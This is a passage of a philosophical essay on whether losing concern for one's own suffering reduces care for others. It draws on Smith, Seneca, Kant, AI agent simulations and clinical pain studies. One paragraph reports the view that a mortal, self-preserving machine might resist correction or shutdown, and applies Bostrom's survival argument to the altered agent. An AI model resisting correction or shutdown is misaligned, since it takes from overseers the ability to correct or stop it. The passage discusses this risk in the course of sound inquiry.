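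In the sixth edition of 1790, Smith added that someone who "feels little for his own misfortunes must always feel less" for other people's, and will be less inclined to relieve them. He also thought that a man who hardly resents being wronged will do less to protect others from wrongs.

He doesn't spell out why this *must* be so, but his theory of sympathy suggests an argument:

1. To feel for someone, I imagine being in her situation.
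2. What I feel as a result is a faint copy of what I would feel if I were really there.
3. So if I would feel little there, I feel even less for her.

How this applies to the altered agent depends on what "feels little" means. An agent with *no pain* imagines the patient's burnt hand but has no pain of its own to copy. An agent that has *pain without unpleasantness* can copy the burning but not the misery. In the running case, a burn still hurts after the nurse takes the pill, so its copy of the patient's pain should hurt too. But the nurse would imagine being in terrible pain and not wanting relief. If its wish to relieve the patient is a copy of the wish for relief it would have in the patient's place, it would no longer wish to relieve the patient.

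Smith's claim compares what people feel for others with what they feel for themselves, so it is consistent with his examples of people feeling something that the other person doesn't. They blush for a rude man who isn't embarrassed, pity a madman who is laughing and singing, and feel sorry for the dead because the grave is cold and dark. Someone who pities the madman is imagining the loss of his own reason, which would horrify him. If anything, these examples suggest that the nurse would struggle to sympathize, because sympathy seems to depend less on the patient's feelings than on how the nurse would feel in the patient's situation.

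Another of Smith's examples is a bigger problem for the argument. A mother who hears her sick baby moaning feels the baby's discomfort and also her own terror about what might happen. Smith uses her to show that sympathy can exceed what the sufferer feels. But the same mother might think nothing of going to work with a fever. By the third step of the argument, she should then feel even less about her baby's fever, which isn't true of plenty of parents. Smith could reply that she would be frightened for herself if she were as helpless as a baby. That seems a strained explanation, because her fear is for the child.

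So "always" is too strong, but Smith may still have noticed a real pattern. The passage goes on to describe a "stupid insensibility to the events of human life", which sounds like dullness about everything. A dull person feels little for himself or for others, just as a man with poor hearing misses both his own doorbell and his neighbour's. Disconnecting his own bell wouldn't make him worse at hearing the neighbour's. So concern for others could survive the pill if general dullness explains the pattern, but should shrink if copying does. "Must" would be justified only if copying were the only way people could care about others, and the mother's fear suggests that they have another.

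Smith also thought that insensible people stop caring whether they act well, because they are indifferent to what their actions cause. That doesn't apply to an agent that cares a great deal about what its actions do to other people, but his remarks about merit apply better. He admired the person who feels the full distress of a calamity and still controls himself, and he thought that insensibility often takes away the merit of self-command. When the altered agent keeps hold of a scalding pot to protect a child, it doesn't have to overcome a wish for relief. Smith might be glad that the agent was there to help, since he considered a hardy constitution the best preparation for great exertions, but he would hesitate to call it brave.

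### Helping without tears

Seneca thought the best people help without feeling pity. In *On Clemency*, which he wrote for the young emperor Nero, he defines clemency as restraint in someone who has the power to take revenge, or gentleness in setting a weaker person's punishment. He considers pity a disorder of the mind caused by the sight of other people's misery, and thinks it resembles clemency only in the way superstition resembles religion.

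Seneca gives several reasons for helping others without sorrow or pity. As a Stoic, he believes that a wise person is always calm and that a great mind can't be sorrowful. He also argues that sorrow makes people worse at helping, because they can't think clearly about what would be useful or what dangers to avoid. In his view, people who feel pity respond to misfortune without asking what caused it, so some are moved by criminals' tears to want them released. He adds that many who want to seem tender-hearted throw money to the poor but shrink from touching them.

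According to Seneca, the wise man does everything a pitying man would do. He comforts people who weep without weeping himself, gives his hand to the shipwrecked, takes in exiles, frees captives and returns children to their mothers.

The altered nurse could work like this, but it isn't quite Seneca's wise man, because it may still weep for its patients and it neglects itself. The Stoics didn't recommend self-neglect. Smith reports them as saying that each person is "first and principally recommended to his own care", so a Stoic nurse would bear the burn calmly but presumably still treat it.

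Seneca reports that critics in his time called Stoicism harsh because it tells people to set aside human feeling and cuts them off from mutual help. He replies that no school is kinder or does more to promote everyone's happiness. This answers the charge that Stoics won't help, but it doesn't explain what would move a calm man to rescue a drowning sailor. Seneca's explanation is that the wise man is born to help everyone, which will seem weak to someone who doubts that human nature works this way.

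Seneca's position has a further difficulty that also affects the altered agent. If a wise man wouldn't be sad about his own shipwreck, why would he go into the sea to save a stranger from one? Seneca could say that a misfortune can be worth preventing without being worth grieving over. That seems right, and a good surgeon probably thinks this way during an operation. But the surgeon would also have her own appendix removed if she needed to, whereas the altered nurse thinks only other people's misfortunes are worth preventing.

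Peter Levine, who has translated the passage, suggests that Seneca's pity is close to what we now call sympathy, and that "compassion" is a better word for the calm goodwill he recommends. Sympathy makes the helper's mood depend on the sufferer's luck, whereas compassion in this sense stays the same whatever state the sufferer is in. That steadiness could help a nurse through a bad night on a burns ward, but the nurse couldn't rely on the feeling to decide which patient to go to first and would have to check the charts and ask.

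Levine wonders whether sympathy leads people towards compassion or distracts them from it. He mentions a Buddhist tradition in which people imagine exchanging themselves with others to move from selfishness to sympathy for particular beings, and then to goodwill towards everyone. If sympathy is a necessary step towards goodwill, an agent that took the pill after that step might keep its goodwill, but one that took it earlier might never develop any.

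### Doing it because one ought to

According to Kant, an agent can help others because it recognises a duty to. James explains that Kant thought a naturally sympathetic person's kindness deserves praise and encouragement, but not the esteem due to an act done from duty. The clearest example of acting from duty is someone who helps despite having no sympathetic temperament. To find out what duty requires, a person asks whether everyone could adopt the rule she is about to act on. Recognising the answer as binding produces a distinct feeling, which Kant calls respect for the moral law.

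Kant distrusted compassion as a guide because nobody can summon it on command and feeling it isn't evidence that the act it prompts is right. But he didn't think people could do without it. He praised the Stoic principle that a wise person shouldn't give way to emotion even over a best friend's misfortune, but added that nature has given us compassion as a "temporary surrogate of reason". He also thought people have a duty to seek out the poor and not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. The altered agent would find that duty easier than most people do, because it has no wish to spare itself.

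Kant would see another advantage in this agent. He thought human evil consists in obeying the moral law only when it doesn't conflict with self-love. The pill removes one part of self-love, concern for one's own suffering, so the agent won't neglect its duties in order to avoid pain. It might still neglect them to finish a book or become famous.

James thinks compassion matters more to Kant's theory than Kant's harsher remarks suggest. It makes people aware that others have aims they care about, and keeps them aware of this when they are tempted to treat others as tools. Without it they risk seeing human life as "a Martian onlooker" would, in the phrase of Martha Nussbaum, a critic of Kant's view of pity. So an agent that lost its compassion along with its self-concern could keep all its principles but gradually stop noticing when they applied.

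The duty to help may depend partly on self-concern. James points out in a note that Kant's argument for the duty relies on people having needs they can't meet alone, so they can't all adopt a rule of never helping. The altered agent could accept a world in which nobody eased its pain, but not one in which nobody ever helped it, because it couldn't help its patients if it were trapped under a fallen beam. This seems to give it a duty to help people get on with their lives. It is less clear that it has a duty to ease the pain of a dying man who has no plans left. To conclude that it does, it would have to consider what the man wants, rather than what it would want in his place.

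Followers of Hume object to the idea of motivation by judgement because they hold that a belief can't move anyone without a desire. Someone who believes there is water in a glass will drink it only if she is thirsty or wants something else that drinking would achieve. Likewise, someone who believes she ought to visit a sick neighbour will stay at home unless she wants to do what she ought to do, or wants to see him.

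The altered nurse seems to support them, at least if it judges its own burn to be as bad as its patient's. If that judgement were enough to move it, it would fetch two doses of morphine, but it fetches one. The obvious explanation is that it wants only the patient's pain to stop. A Kantian can reply that the nurse also has different beliefs about the two burns, since it thinks that helping the patient is a duty and that taking morphine itself is optional. We could test this by persuading the nurse that it ought to take the morphine. If it agreed and still did nothing, we would have less reason to trust its sense of duty to keep it helping its patients.

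If the pill removes only self-concern, the Humean objection gives no reason to worry about the nurse's patients, because the nurse's concern for others is already a desire and the pill doesn't affect it. The objection becomes serious if that concern turns out to depend on self-concern, because duty would then have to motivate the nurse instead.

### Simulated hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used simulated agents to test whether seeing another's need is enough to make an agent help. In their simplest game, two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, a high level has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent eats. One agent controls the food and either eats it or passes it to its partner, which can't take any actions. The game ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a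 row.

The agent with the food learns by trial and error to reduce its *drive*, a number that is larger when its energy is low. In one version it knows only its own energy, and in another it can also see its partner's. In a third, the partner's drive counts towards its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

A fourth version can see the partner's energy and also has its drive coupled to the partner's in this way.

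Agents without the coupling rarely passed any food, even when they could see that their partner needed it. Coupled agents learnt to keep both themselves and their partner fed. Those that could also see their partner's energy passed food when it was most needed, while the others passed it all the time. Yoshida and Man found that helping also depended on the coupling in two larger worlds where agents had to carry food to each other.

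The experiment's design partly guaranteed this result, because in the simplest game an agent that learns only from its own energy always does best by eating. So the experiment can't show that a belief never moves a person, but it does illustrate the Humean point that information about someone's need isn't by itself a motive. It also counts against the idea that being vulnerable is enough to make an agent kind, since all these agents could run out of energy.

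The equation resembles the sum w × S + O, but its adjustable weight is on the partner. The altered agent would have D(partner) and no D(own). Yoshida and Man didn't test such an agent, but nothing in the equation suggests that it would stop sharing. The equation doesn't specify how the coupling works in a mind with feelings, and it fits two different motives. The partner's hunger might upset the agent, which then shares food to stop feeling upset. Psychologists call this motive personal distress, and the pill would remove it. Or the agent might want the partner to be fed, which is closer to empathic concern and which the pill should not affect.

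A further experiment comes closer to Smith. The agent saw only an outward "expression" of its partner's energy, not the energy itself. It learnt to work out its own energy from its expressions, then used the same method on its partner. In one of the larger worlds, agents with both the coupling and information about the partner kept the pair alive for roughly 2,600 to 2,800 steps if they had learnt to read expressions, and for fewer than 1,200 if they hadn't. Without the coupling, the pair lasted fewer than 400 steps either way.

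These agents used their own states to understand others, as Smith thought people do, but their motive to help had to come from elsewhere. If people are similar, an agent that suffers but doesn't care about its own suffering can still understand its patients, because it knows how a burn feels. An agent that has never felt pain would have to learn about it in some other way.

### A curse, and a machine that can die

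In a thought experiment that goes much further than the pill, a curse has taken away all your good and bad feelings. You can't enjoy anything, nothing hurts or worries you, and you can't die or lift the curse. Everyone else still has normal feelings, and you still understand what it means for them to be happy or in pain. What would you do?

The author guesses that at least some people under the curse would help others, because nothing else would seem worth doing. On this view, feelings may be necessary for learning what the world is like, but they aren't the main reason people go on acting morally. For example, someone who noticed that she now enjoyed hurting people probably wouldn't start doing it. The author infers that it is possible to build an AI that has roughly the cursed person's state of mind and acts morally for the same reason.

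The guess may come partly from an illusion that Smith described. He thought we dread death because we imagine being in the grave with our living minds, still able to be bothered by it. Similarly, people who imagine being cursed may carry over their present concern for others. And even if nothing else is worth doing, it doesn't follow that helping is. The cursed person could sit on a bench for ten thousand years without getting bored. The author claims only that some possible agents would start helping people, not that a real human who lost all feeling would. A follower of Hume could accept this and add that whoever builds such an AI has to give it a motive to help. The altered agent is a much easier case than the cursed person because it still has its emotions and its affection for other people.

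Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, recommend almost the opposite way of making machines care, which is to make them vulnerable and mortal. An agent whose body can wear out, and which can end up in states it can't recover from, has to keep its options open if it wants to last. They call its influence over the variety of its possible futures *empowerment*. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it has a reason to keep reliable partners in good condition. Because it can't fully control even itself, it may eventually stop drawing a sharp line between itself and the partners it depends on, and so protect them as part of looking after itself.

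This restates, in the language of machine learning, Rousseau's idea that human weakness makes people sociable. The evidence for it is still slight. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the food-sharing experiments as the most relevant, but the agents in those experiments shared only after the researchers had made the partner's need part of the agents' own drive. They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but its designers had included the pet's states in what it represented. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether care would emerge from vulnerability and mutual dependence over long periods.

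Care that begins this way might also be selective. An agent that helped others only to protect its own future would have no reason to sit with a dying stranger, because he doesn't widen anyone's options. The altered agent would still have a reason to sit with him. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to keep itself going might resist being corrected or shut down, but they think powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. The altered agent doesn't entirely avoid the risk of resisting correction or shutdown, because Bostrom's argument about survival implies that it would usually want to stay alive to go on helping.

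### Which predictions can be tested?

These theories make different predictions about people who have never felt pain and people who felt it normally until adulthood and then stopped minding it.

| If people help those in pain because… | Someone who never felt pain | Someone who stopped minding pain |
|---|---|---|
| they fear the same pain | feels little pity for pain | feels less pity than before |
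| they know what pain is like | misjudges pain, but helps once aware of it | helps as before |
| they copy their own reaction to pain | feels little for people in pain | feels less than before |
| they judge that they ought to | helps once aware of the pain | helps as before |

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are close to the first kind, and patients with pain asymbolia are close to the second. If people who had never felt pain were bad at judging how much others hurt, but helped readily once someone told them, that would suggest knowledge matters more than fear and copying. Patients who stop minding pain after brain damage are harder to interpret, because the damage may have dulled other feelings too. Giving healthy people a drug that dulls pain for an hour or two is a cleaner test, provided the drug doesn't also dull their other feelings.

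Observers will find it hard to tell whether someone helps because she knows what pain is like and cares about it, or because she thinks she ought to. James notes a similar difficulty in Kant's theory, where it is hard to be sure that duty is the main motive when compassion is also present. The two motives are easiest to tell apart when compassion fails. A nurse at the end of a double shift probably feels little sympathy for a patient who has insulted her all night, so if she still brings the morphine on time, she is likely acting from another motive.

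Simulations could test some of the other claims. Researchers could rerun the food-sharing game but remove the agent's own hunger from its drive and keep its partner's. To succeed, the agent would have to learn to eat just often enough to keep feeding its partner, the instrumental self-care that the altered agent depends on. To test the vulnerability proposal, they could leave out the coupling, make the agents depend on each other over much longer periods, and see whether sharing appears. They could then add a hungry partner that can never do anything in return. If the agents fed every partner except that one, they would have learnt to trade rather than to care about another's hunger for its own sake.

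## What do people who do not feel or do not mind pain show?

Adam Smith thought that anyone who feels little for his own misfortunes must feel even less for other people's. Studying people who have never felt pain seems an obvious way to check this. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a boy in Newfoundland who couldn't take off his shoe because a nail had gone through the sole and into his foot without his noticing. When he was three, he broke a bone in his foot and kept walking on it. He has a form of congenital insensitivity to pain in which a mutation disables a channel on pain-sensing nerve endings, though he can still feel touch, heat and vibration. A boy in Pakistan who also couldn't feel pain used to entertain people by sticking knives in his arms, and died jumping off a roof.

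The condition is close to *no pain*, but it doesn't remove all suffering. The case report *tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a patient whose only pain was a headache linked to a bereavement. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, notes that people who can't feel pain may still try to avoid injury. So studying these patients can help show whether concern for others depends on having felt pain, but not whether it depends on self-concern, which they still have.

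### Judging other people's pain

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared healthy controls with patients who had congenital insensitivity to pain. According to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, none of the twelve patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied temperatures of 0 and 50°C.

On a questionnaire, the patients rated from 1 to 10 how much various events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the controls'. They were also about as likely as the controls to see pain in people's faces. The patients then watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly twisting his ankle. The clips contained no visible or audible signs of pain. The patients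 rated these accidents as less painful than the controls did, and their ratings varied more. They also had weaker unpleasant reactions to the clips.

These results fit poorly with the theory that people pity only what they fear for themselves. The patients had no reason to fear the pain of a dentist's drill, but they scored about as high as the controls on a test of how readily people share others' feelings. However, the test covers feelings in general, so a patient could score well by being moved by other people's grief.

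The patients reacted less strongly to the clips, as one would expect if people partly copy their own response to pain. But the patients also thought the accidents hurt less. Someone who thinks a fall hurt 4 out of 10 will be less upset by it than someone who thinks it hurt 7, even if they care equally about the gymnast. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to tell everyone how much each fall hurt and then measure their reactions.

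Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings to both the faces and the accidents, but there was no such link among the controls. A control who sees a gymnast land badly can remember the pain of a fall of her own, so her rating needn't depend much on how readily she shares other people's feelings. A patient has no such memory and has to think harder about what the gymnast feels. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate other people's pain when emotional cues are missing, unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

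Twelve patients is a small sample for a conclusion like this. Even a strong observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the study could miss modest differences between patients and controls. It also measured only what people judged and felt, so it doesn't show whether they would help.

### What the brain scans add

Danziger's team then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the insula and part of the cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Many researchers had taken activity in these regions as a sign that people understand another's pain by simulating it in their own pain circuits. But the patients had never felt pain, so they presumably had no experience of it to simulate.

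The team suggested that these regions respond to how distressing the sight is, and that the patients may have drawn on other painful experiences, such as grief or exclusion. Two differences between the groups support the idea that the patients' responses arose differently. More activity in these regions went with more physical arousal in the controls but not in the patients. In the patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions near the brain's midline that help people take another person's perspective.

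Noigroup's *hard to ignore* describes a later experiment in which researchers applied painful pressure to two people with congenital insensitivity and found normal activity in the regions that usually respond to pain. If those regions can be active while someone feels no pain of her own, their activity in the earlier scans doesn't show that the patients were feeling other people's pain.

### Feeling pain and not minding it

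Pain asymbolia looks like a better test, because people with the condition used to feel pain normally and then stopped minding it. The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, doctors have reported only about 30 cases, usually after damage in or near the insula.

According to Bain's summary of the case reports, most of these patients didn't pull away when doctors pinched, pricked or shocked them, and those who did were slow about it. They rarely grimaced, and some laughed. They weren't angry with the people hurting them. But they said they felt pain, and their hearts sped up and they sweated, much as other people do.

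The patients also ignored dangers that hadn't hurt them yet. They stayed calm when an examiner came at them with a hammer or a knife. One man recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but didn't get out of the way, and he nearly died. Some patients put their fingers in flames. They seemed even worse at learning to avoid injury than people who have never felt pain.

Nikola Grahek, whose 2007 book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* drew philosophers' attention to asymbolia, thought that these patients' pain had lost its unpleasantness. That would explain why they don't wince, but not how the man reacted to the lorry. Most people get out of the way of a lorry because they don't want it to crush them, and they would still have that reason if they expected the collision to be painless.

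Klein (2015), in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that asymbolia patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. On this view, their pain may be normal, but their relation to it has changed. Bain compares Grahek's patient to a burglar alarm that detects an intruder but doesn't ring, and Klein's to one that rings but nobody comes.

Klein's view explains the lorry, but Bain thinks it has trouble explaining the wincing. Suppose a patient's hand is in scalding water and the pain feels as horrible as ever. He may not care what happens to his hand, but it is unclear why he wouldn't pull it out just to stop the horrible feeling, or why he would say that the feeling doesn't bother him.

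Bain combines the two views. He thinks a pain is unpleasant because it presents damage to one's body as *bad*, and that it can do this only for someone who cares about her body. If a rock is falling towards a vase, two people can both see that the vase will break, but only the one who cares about it will be afraid. Similarly, the patient feels the damage to his hand but it doesn't strike him as bad, so the pain isn't unpleasant and he has no urge to move.

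One problem for the account is that at least one patient still got thirsty and drank, which suggests that he cared about his body in some way. Bain suggests that caring whether one's body gets damaged may be separate from caring whether it gets what it needs. That is possible, but Bain introduced the distinction to answer this objection, and it would need evidence of its own.

If Bain is right, asymbolia is an example of pain without unpleasantness. If Klein is right and the pain is still unpleasant, it is an example of suffering without concern, which is what the pill is supposed to produce. On Bain's theory, a pill that stopped the agent caring about its body would also make its pain less unpleasant, so the earlier agent would have much less to lose by taking it. But the pill in the running case removes only concern about suffering. The altered agent still wants a working hand so that it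 can drive its neighbour to hospital. If caring about its hand for this reason is enough to make pain unpleasant, its burns will be as unpleasant as before.

*Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (Gerrans 2020) develops Klein's suggestion that patients with pain asymbolia feel pain in their bodies without feeling that it is theirs. It connects this with depersonalization, in which people feel detached from their own experiences. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans 2024) quotes a person with depersonalization who said that pain in their body felt "as if it were somebody else's pain".

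It would be odd if the altered agent literally felt that its pain belonged to someone else, because it cares a great deal about other people's pain. If its burnt hand seemed to be another person's, it should hurry to relieve the pain, and so it might look after itself rather well.

### Do these patients feel pain at all?

*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) argues that the case reports are too messy to support any of these theories. Some patients said that a pinprick hurt, but one of them added that she didn't know what it really was and that perhaps her heart hurt. Two others repeatedly said that a pin didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. Many had trouble understanding or using language after their brain damage, so it is hard to know what they meant by "hurt".

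The best measurements come from a 1988 study by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues. They asked three patients and five controls to say when an increasing electric current first became painful and when it became intolerable. The patients first called it painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps and the controls at 3.9, though with only three patients, it is hard to say whether that difference means anything. So the patients could recognise roughly when a current would hurt most people, but the gap between painful and intolerable was more than 600% greater for them than for the controls.

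Griffith and Kind also find a contradiction in Grahek's view. If pain by its nature has several parts, including unpleasantness, then an experience with only one of those parts can't be pain. They conclude that philosophers should stop using asymbolia as evidence about pain until better data exist. They also conclude that asymbolia may be a symptom of several conditions rather than a condition itself.

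Philosophers who think the patients do feel pain have good answers to some of these objections. Brain damage usually affects several abilities at once, so language problems are unsurprising, and a few patients didn't have them. People whose pain has suddenly changed may well struggle to describe it. Patients who never report any pain may simply have the wrong diagnosis. As for the contradiction, some members of a kind can lack a part that is typical of it. Humans typically have kidneys, but a person who has lost both and lives on dialysis is still human.

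Asymbolia is the main real-life example of not minding pain, but these answers show only that the patients could be feeling it. There is also some doubt about whether damage to the insula causes asymbolia. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues say in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015) that nobody had replicated Berthier's finding. They studied Roger, who at 28 had an infection that destroyed about 90% of his insula and nearly all of two other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain.

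On four days, the researchers put one of Roger's hands in water at 0°C and asked him to keep it there as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for a group of healthy men. In three of the four trials he gave the highest possible pain rating, and he shouted throughout. Roger's injury was almost thirty years old and his brain may have reorganised since, whereas Berthier's patients had recently had strokes. Even so, his case shows that a person can lose most of the insula and still mind pain very much.

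Roger had no trouble with the idea of a pain that doesn't bother someone. He has diabetes, and he said that pricking his finger for blood tests is painful but he has to do it.

Patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain may resemble the altered agent more than people with asymbolia do. They said the pain was still there but they no longer minded it, and they still winced and pulled away from new pains. Bain suspects that the operation made them less anxious about the pain without making it less unpleasant. The altered agent also winces at a burn and dislikes it, but does nothing further about it. But lobotomy patients were relaxed about many things besides pain, so if one of them had neglected a sick friend, nobody could have attributed the neglect specifically to the loss of self-concern.

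### Has anyone measured their concern for others?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much people with asymbolia care about others. The case reports describe how patients reacted when doctors threatened or hurt the patients themselves. They suggest that some patients were cheerful and polite, and that at least some could still feel other negative emotions, but a person can be polite to a doctor without caring much about anyone.

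To test whether a patient resembles the altered agent, an examiner could threaten to punch the patient, as Berthier's team did, and then threaten to punch a nurse. A patient who sat still for the first threat but shouted a warning at the second would closely resemble the agent. One who ignored both might no longer recognise threats to anybody, or might no longer care about anybody.

Some evidence comes from people with damage to nearby parts of the brain. Mount Sinai's *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy* describes a study of three patients who had lost part of the front of the insula in tumour surgery. They were worse at perceiving pain in photographs than nine patients with damage elsewhere and 14 healthy people. Separately, 17 patients with tumours in the insula reported less empathic concern than healthy people or patients with tumours elsewhere.

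This may not support Smith, because these patients didn't have asymbolia, which Gerrans associates with damage further back in the insula. The operations may also have affected both abilities because they rely on nearby parts of the brain, not because one depends on the other.

### Little pain and little anxiety

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, came to doctors' attention in her sixties when she needed no painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful. A 2019 report in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* describes a lifetime of painless cuts and burns, which tended to heal quickly. In a passage Gerrans quotes, it says she often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed an injury.

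She has a common variant of the gene for an enzyme called FAAH and a small deletion near that gene, both of which affect the enzyme. FAAH normally breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide. She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and reported memory lapses.

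Cameron's low anxiety makes her case interesting for the question about the pill. People with the usual forms of congenital insensitivity can still dread the future, but she seems to feel little pain and to worry little about what is coming. The researchers were looking for new ways to treat pain, and their published findings are about genes, pain and mood rather than concern for others. Even if they had also tested concern for others, one person's score could show only that it can occur with low anxiety, not how often it does or what would happen to someone who lost her anxiety halfway through life.

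### Psychopaths and kidney donors

The most worrying evidence about the pill comes from psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse. In experiments going back to the 1950s, psychopathic offenders tended to sweat less than other people while expecting an electric shock. *Pain Processing in a Social Context* cites a study that found higher pain thresholds in people with psychopathic tendencies. According to *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch*, psychopaths can usually tell what others are thinking and feeling as well as anyone, but they lack the normal emotional reaction and sympathy. So people who fear less for themselves often care less about others, as Smith would have expected.

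Brain scans haven't done much to explain this. Some show a weaker response in the insula in people with psychopathic traits, but Feinstein and colleagues mention a study in which psychopaths had an unusually strong response there while watching others in pain.

In 2014 the psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The donors' right amygdala, a region involved in fear, was larger than in controls and responded more strongly to frightened faces. Studies of psychopaths had found the reverse. In later work by the same group, donors' brain responses to a stranger's pain resembled their responses to their own pain more closely than other people's did. These findings suggest that donors are, if anything, unusually sensitive to fear and pain in others. If the best way to become an altruist were to stop minding one's own pain, one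 might have expected donors to be hard to frighten and hard to hurt.

Donating a kidney doesn't show weak self-concern either. Suppose the operation causes the donor 5 units of suffering and spares the recipient 100. In the sum w × S + O, donating is better whenever 5 × w is less than 100, so a person could care about her own suffering 19 times as much as a stranger's and still donate. The numbers are invented, but years of dialysis are much worse than a few weeks of soreness, and donors have anaesthetics like other surgical patients.

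### Why the correlation doesn't settle it

Psychopaths and kidney donors both fit the idea that people who feel more for themselves feel more for others, but they don't show that one causes the other. Weak fear might stop a child from learning what it is like to be frightened, so he never comes to care about frightening other people. Or all his feelings may be dull, like those of the insensible people Smith described, without his weak fear causing his weak concern for others or the reverse. The pill would be dangerous only in the first case, and only if an adult's concern for others still depended on his fear.

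Studies may also exaggerate the link between callousness and fearlessness because most have looked at criminal offenders. Suppose that 10 of 100 callous people have little fear, and that 5 of those 10 end up in prison because the threat of punishment doesn't stop them. Of the other 90, who are afraid of prison, only 5 end up there. Half of the callous prisoners will then be fearless, compared with a tenth of callous people in general, even if callousness and fear are unrelated. Meanwhile, fearless people who care about others may be working as firefighters and so be left out of studies of psychopathy.

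Selection probably isn't the full explanation, since researchers have also found unusual responses to others' pain in people with psychopathic traits who have never been to prison. Kidney donors are also selected, because hospitals screen them for physical and mental health. Marsh's team scanned them after they had decided to donate, so the screening or having donated may explain some of what sets them apart.

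### Poor models of a chosen change

None of these groups matches the altered agent closely, as the table shows.

| Group | Nearest of the four changes | Main difference from the altered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | *No pain* | Still cares about itself |
| Pain asymbolia | *Pain without unpleasantness* (Grahek, Bain) or *suffering without concern* (Klein) | Ignores danger to its body, even when that would stop it helping anyone |
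| Lobotomy for chronic pain | *Suffering without concern* | Cares less about many other things |
| Jo Cameron | *No pain*, with little anxiety | Has little pain to be indifferent to |
| Psychopathy | None, though weak fear resembles indifference to future suffering | Had weak concern for others to begin with |
| Kidney donors | *Concern that is given no weight in decisions*, but only on the surface | Weighs its own suffering and decides that the stranger's is greater |

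People born without pain have had their whole lives to find other ways of understanding it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that their brains developed differently as a result, which would explain how they can respond to others' pain without having felt their own. An adult who took the pill would have relied on her own reactions for decades and might have no replacement ready. But she would remember what pain is like, which the patients can't. So neither their good results nor their mistakes about accident videos reliably predict how she would respond.

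The experiments include only patients who survived childhood. The Pakistani boy who jumped off the roof died before researchers could study him. If attentive, careful children are more likely to survive and are also better at noticing how other people feel, the adults Danziger's team tested may give too favourable a picture of how growing up without pain affects people.

Strokes, tumours and lobotomies change people in adulthood, as the pill would, but they also damage nearby parts of the brain. Doctors also rarely know how much a patient cared about other people before the stroke. A patient who seems cold afterwards may always have been cold, or she may be frightened, exhausted and struggling to find words.

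A chosen change would also differ because the people who chose it wouldn't be a random group. Somebody who gives up her self-concern in order to help others presumably cares about them a lot already, while strokes happen to people regardless of how kind they are. A fairer comparison would test the same healthy people with and without a drug that dulls their pain.

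## Does dulling a person's own pain make them help others less?

Researchers have dulled healthy people's pain with sham painkillers, hypnosis and paracetamol. Most wanted to test the *shared-representation hypothesis*, the idea that people register others' pain partly with the brain systems that process their own. It resembles Adam Smith's view that we feel for our brother on the rack by imagining ourselves in his place.

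The hypothesis grew out of brain scans. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) explains that parts of the insula and cingulate cortex tend to become active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. This doesn't show that the brain is doing the same thing each time, because the same region can be active during different processes. A better test is to change people's own pain. If the hypothesis is right, dulling it should also dull their response to other people's pain, and restoring it should restore that response.

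Early experiments by Markus Rütgen and colleagues supported both predictions. Volunteers who took an inert pill they believed was a strong painkiller felt less pain themselves and found another person's pain less unpleasant to watch. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's opioid system, prevented both effects. But Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, say the mechanism behind such results is still unclear. Opioids might affect the two responses separately, just as alcohol can slow a person's walking and typing without either one slowing the other.

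Even if the hypothesis is true, the pill wouldn't clearly reduce the agent's concern for others. The agent's burns hurt as much as before, so it should still be able to use the same system to register its patients' pain. But that system might also produce the wish for relief, which the pill removes, and the agent might then care less about relieving its patients' pain.

### Squeezing to spare someone a shock

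People can feel less empathy for someone and still help them as much. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) measured both empathy and helping in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*. They preregistered their hypotheses and compared 45 people who took a sham painkiller with 45 who took nothing.

Each participant came with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. A medical student posing as a doctor gave the placebo group an inert pill and called it a powerful painkiller. To make this convincing, the researchers then gave this group medium shocks and told them they had earlier rated the same shocks as very painful.

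In the helping task, the participant made 75 choices between resting and squeezing a hand grip. If she rested, her partner would get six painful shocks. If she squeezed hard enough, she would spare her partner one to five of them. The required squeeze ranged from 30% to 70% of her maximum strength, and she had to reach it for at least one second out of three. If she chose to help but fell short, her partner would get ten shocks. The partner received no shocks, but the participant didn't know that.

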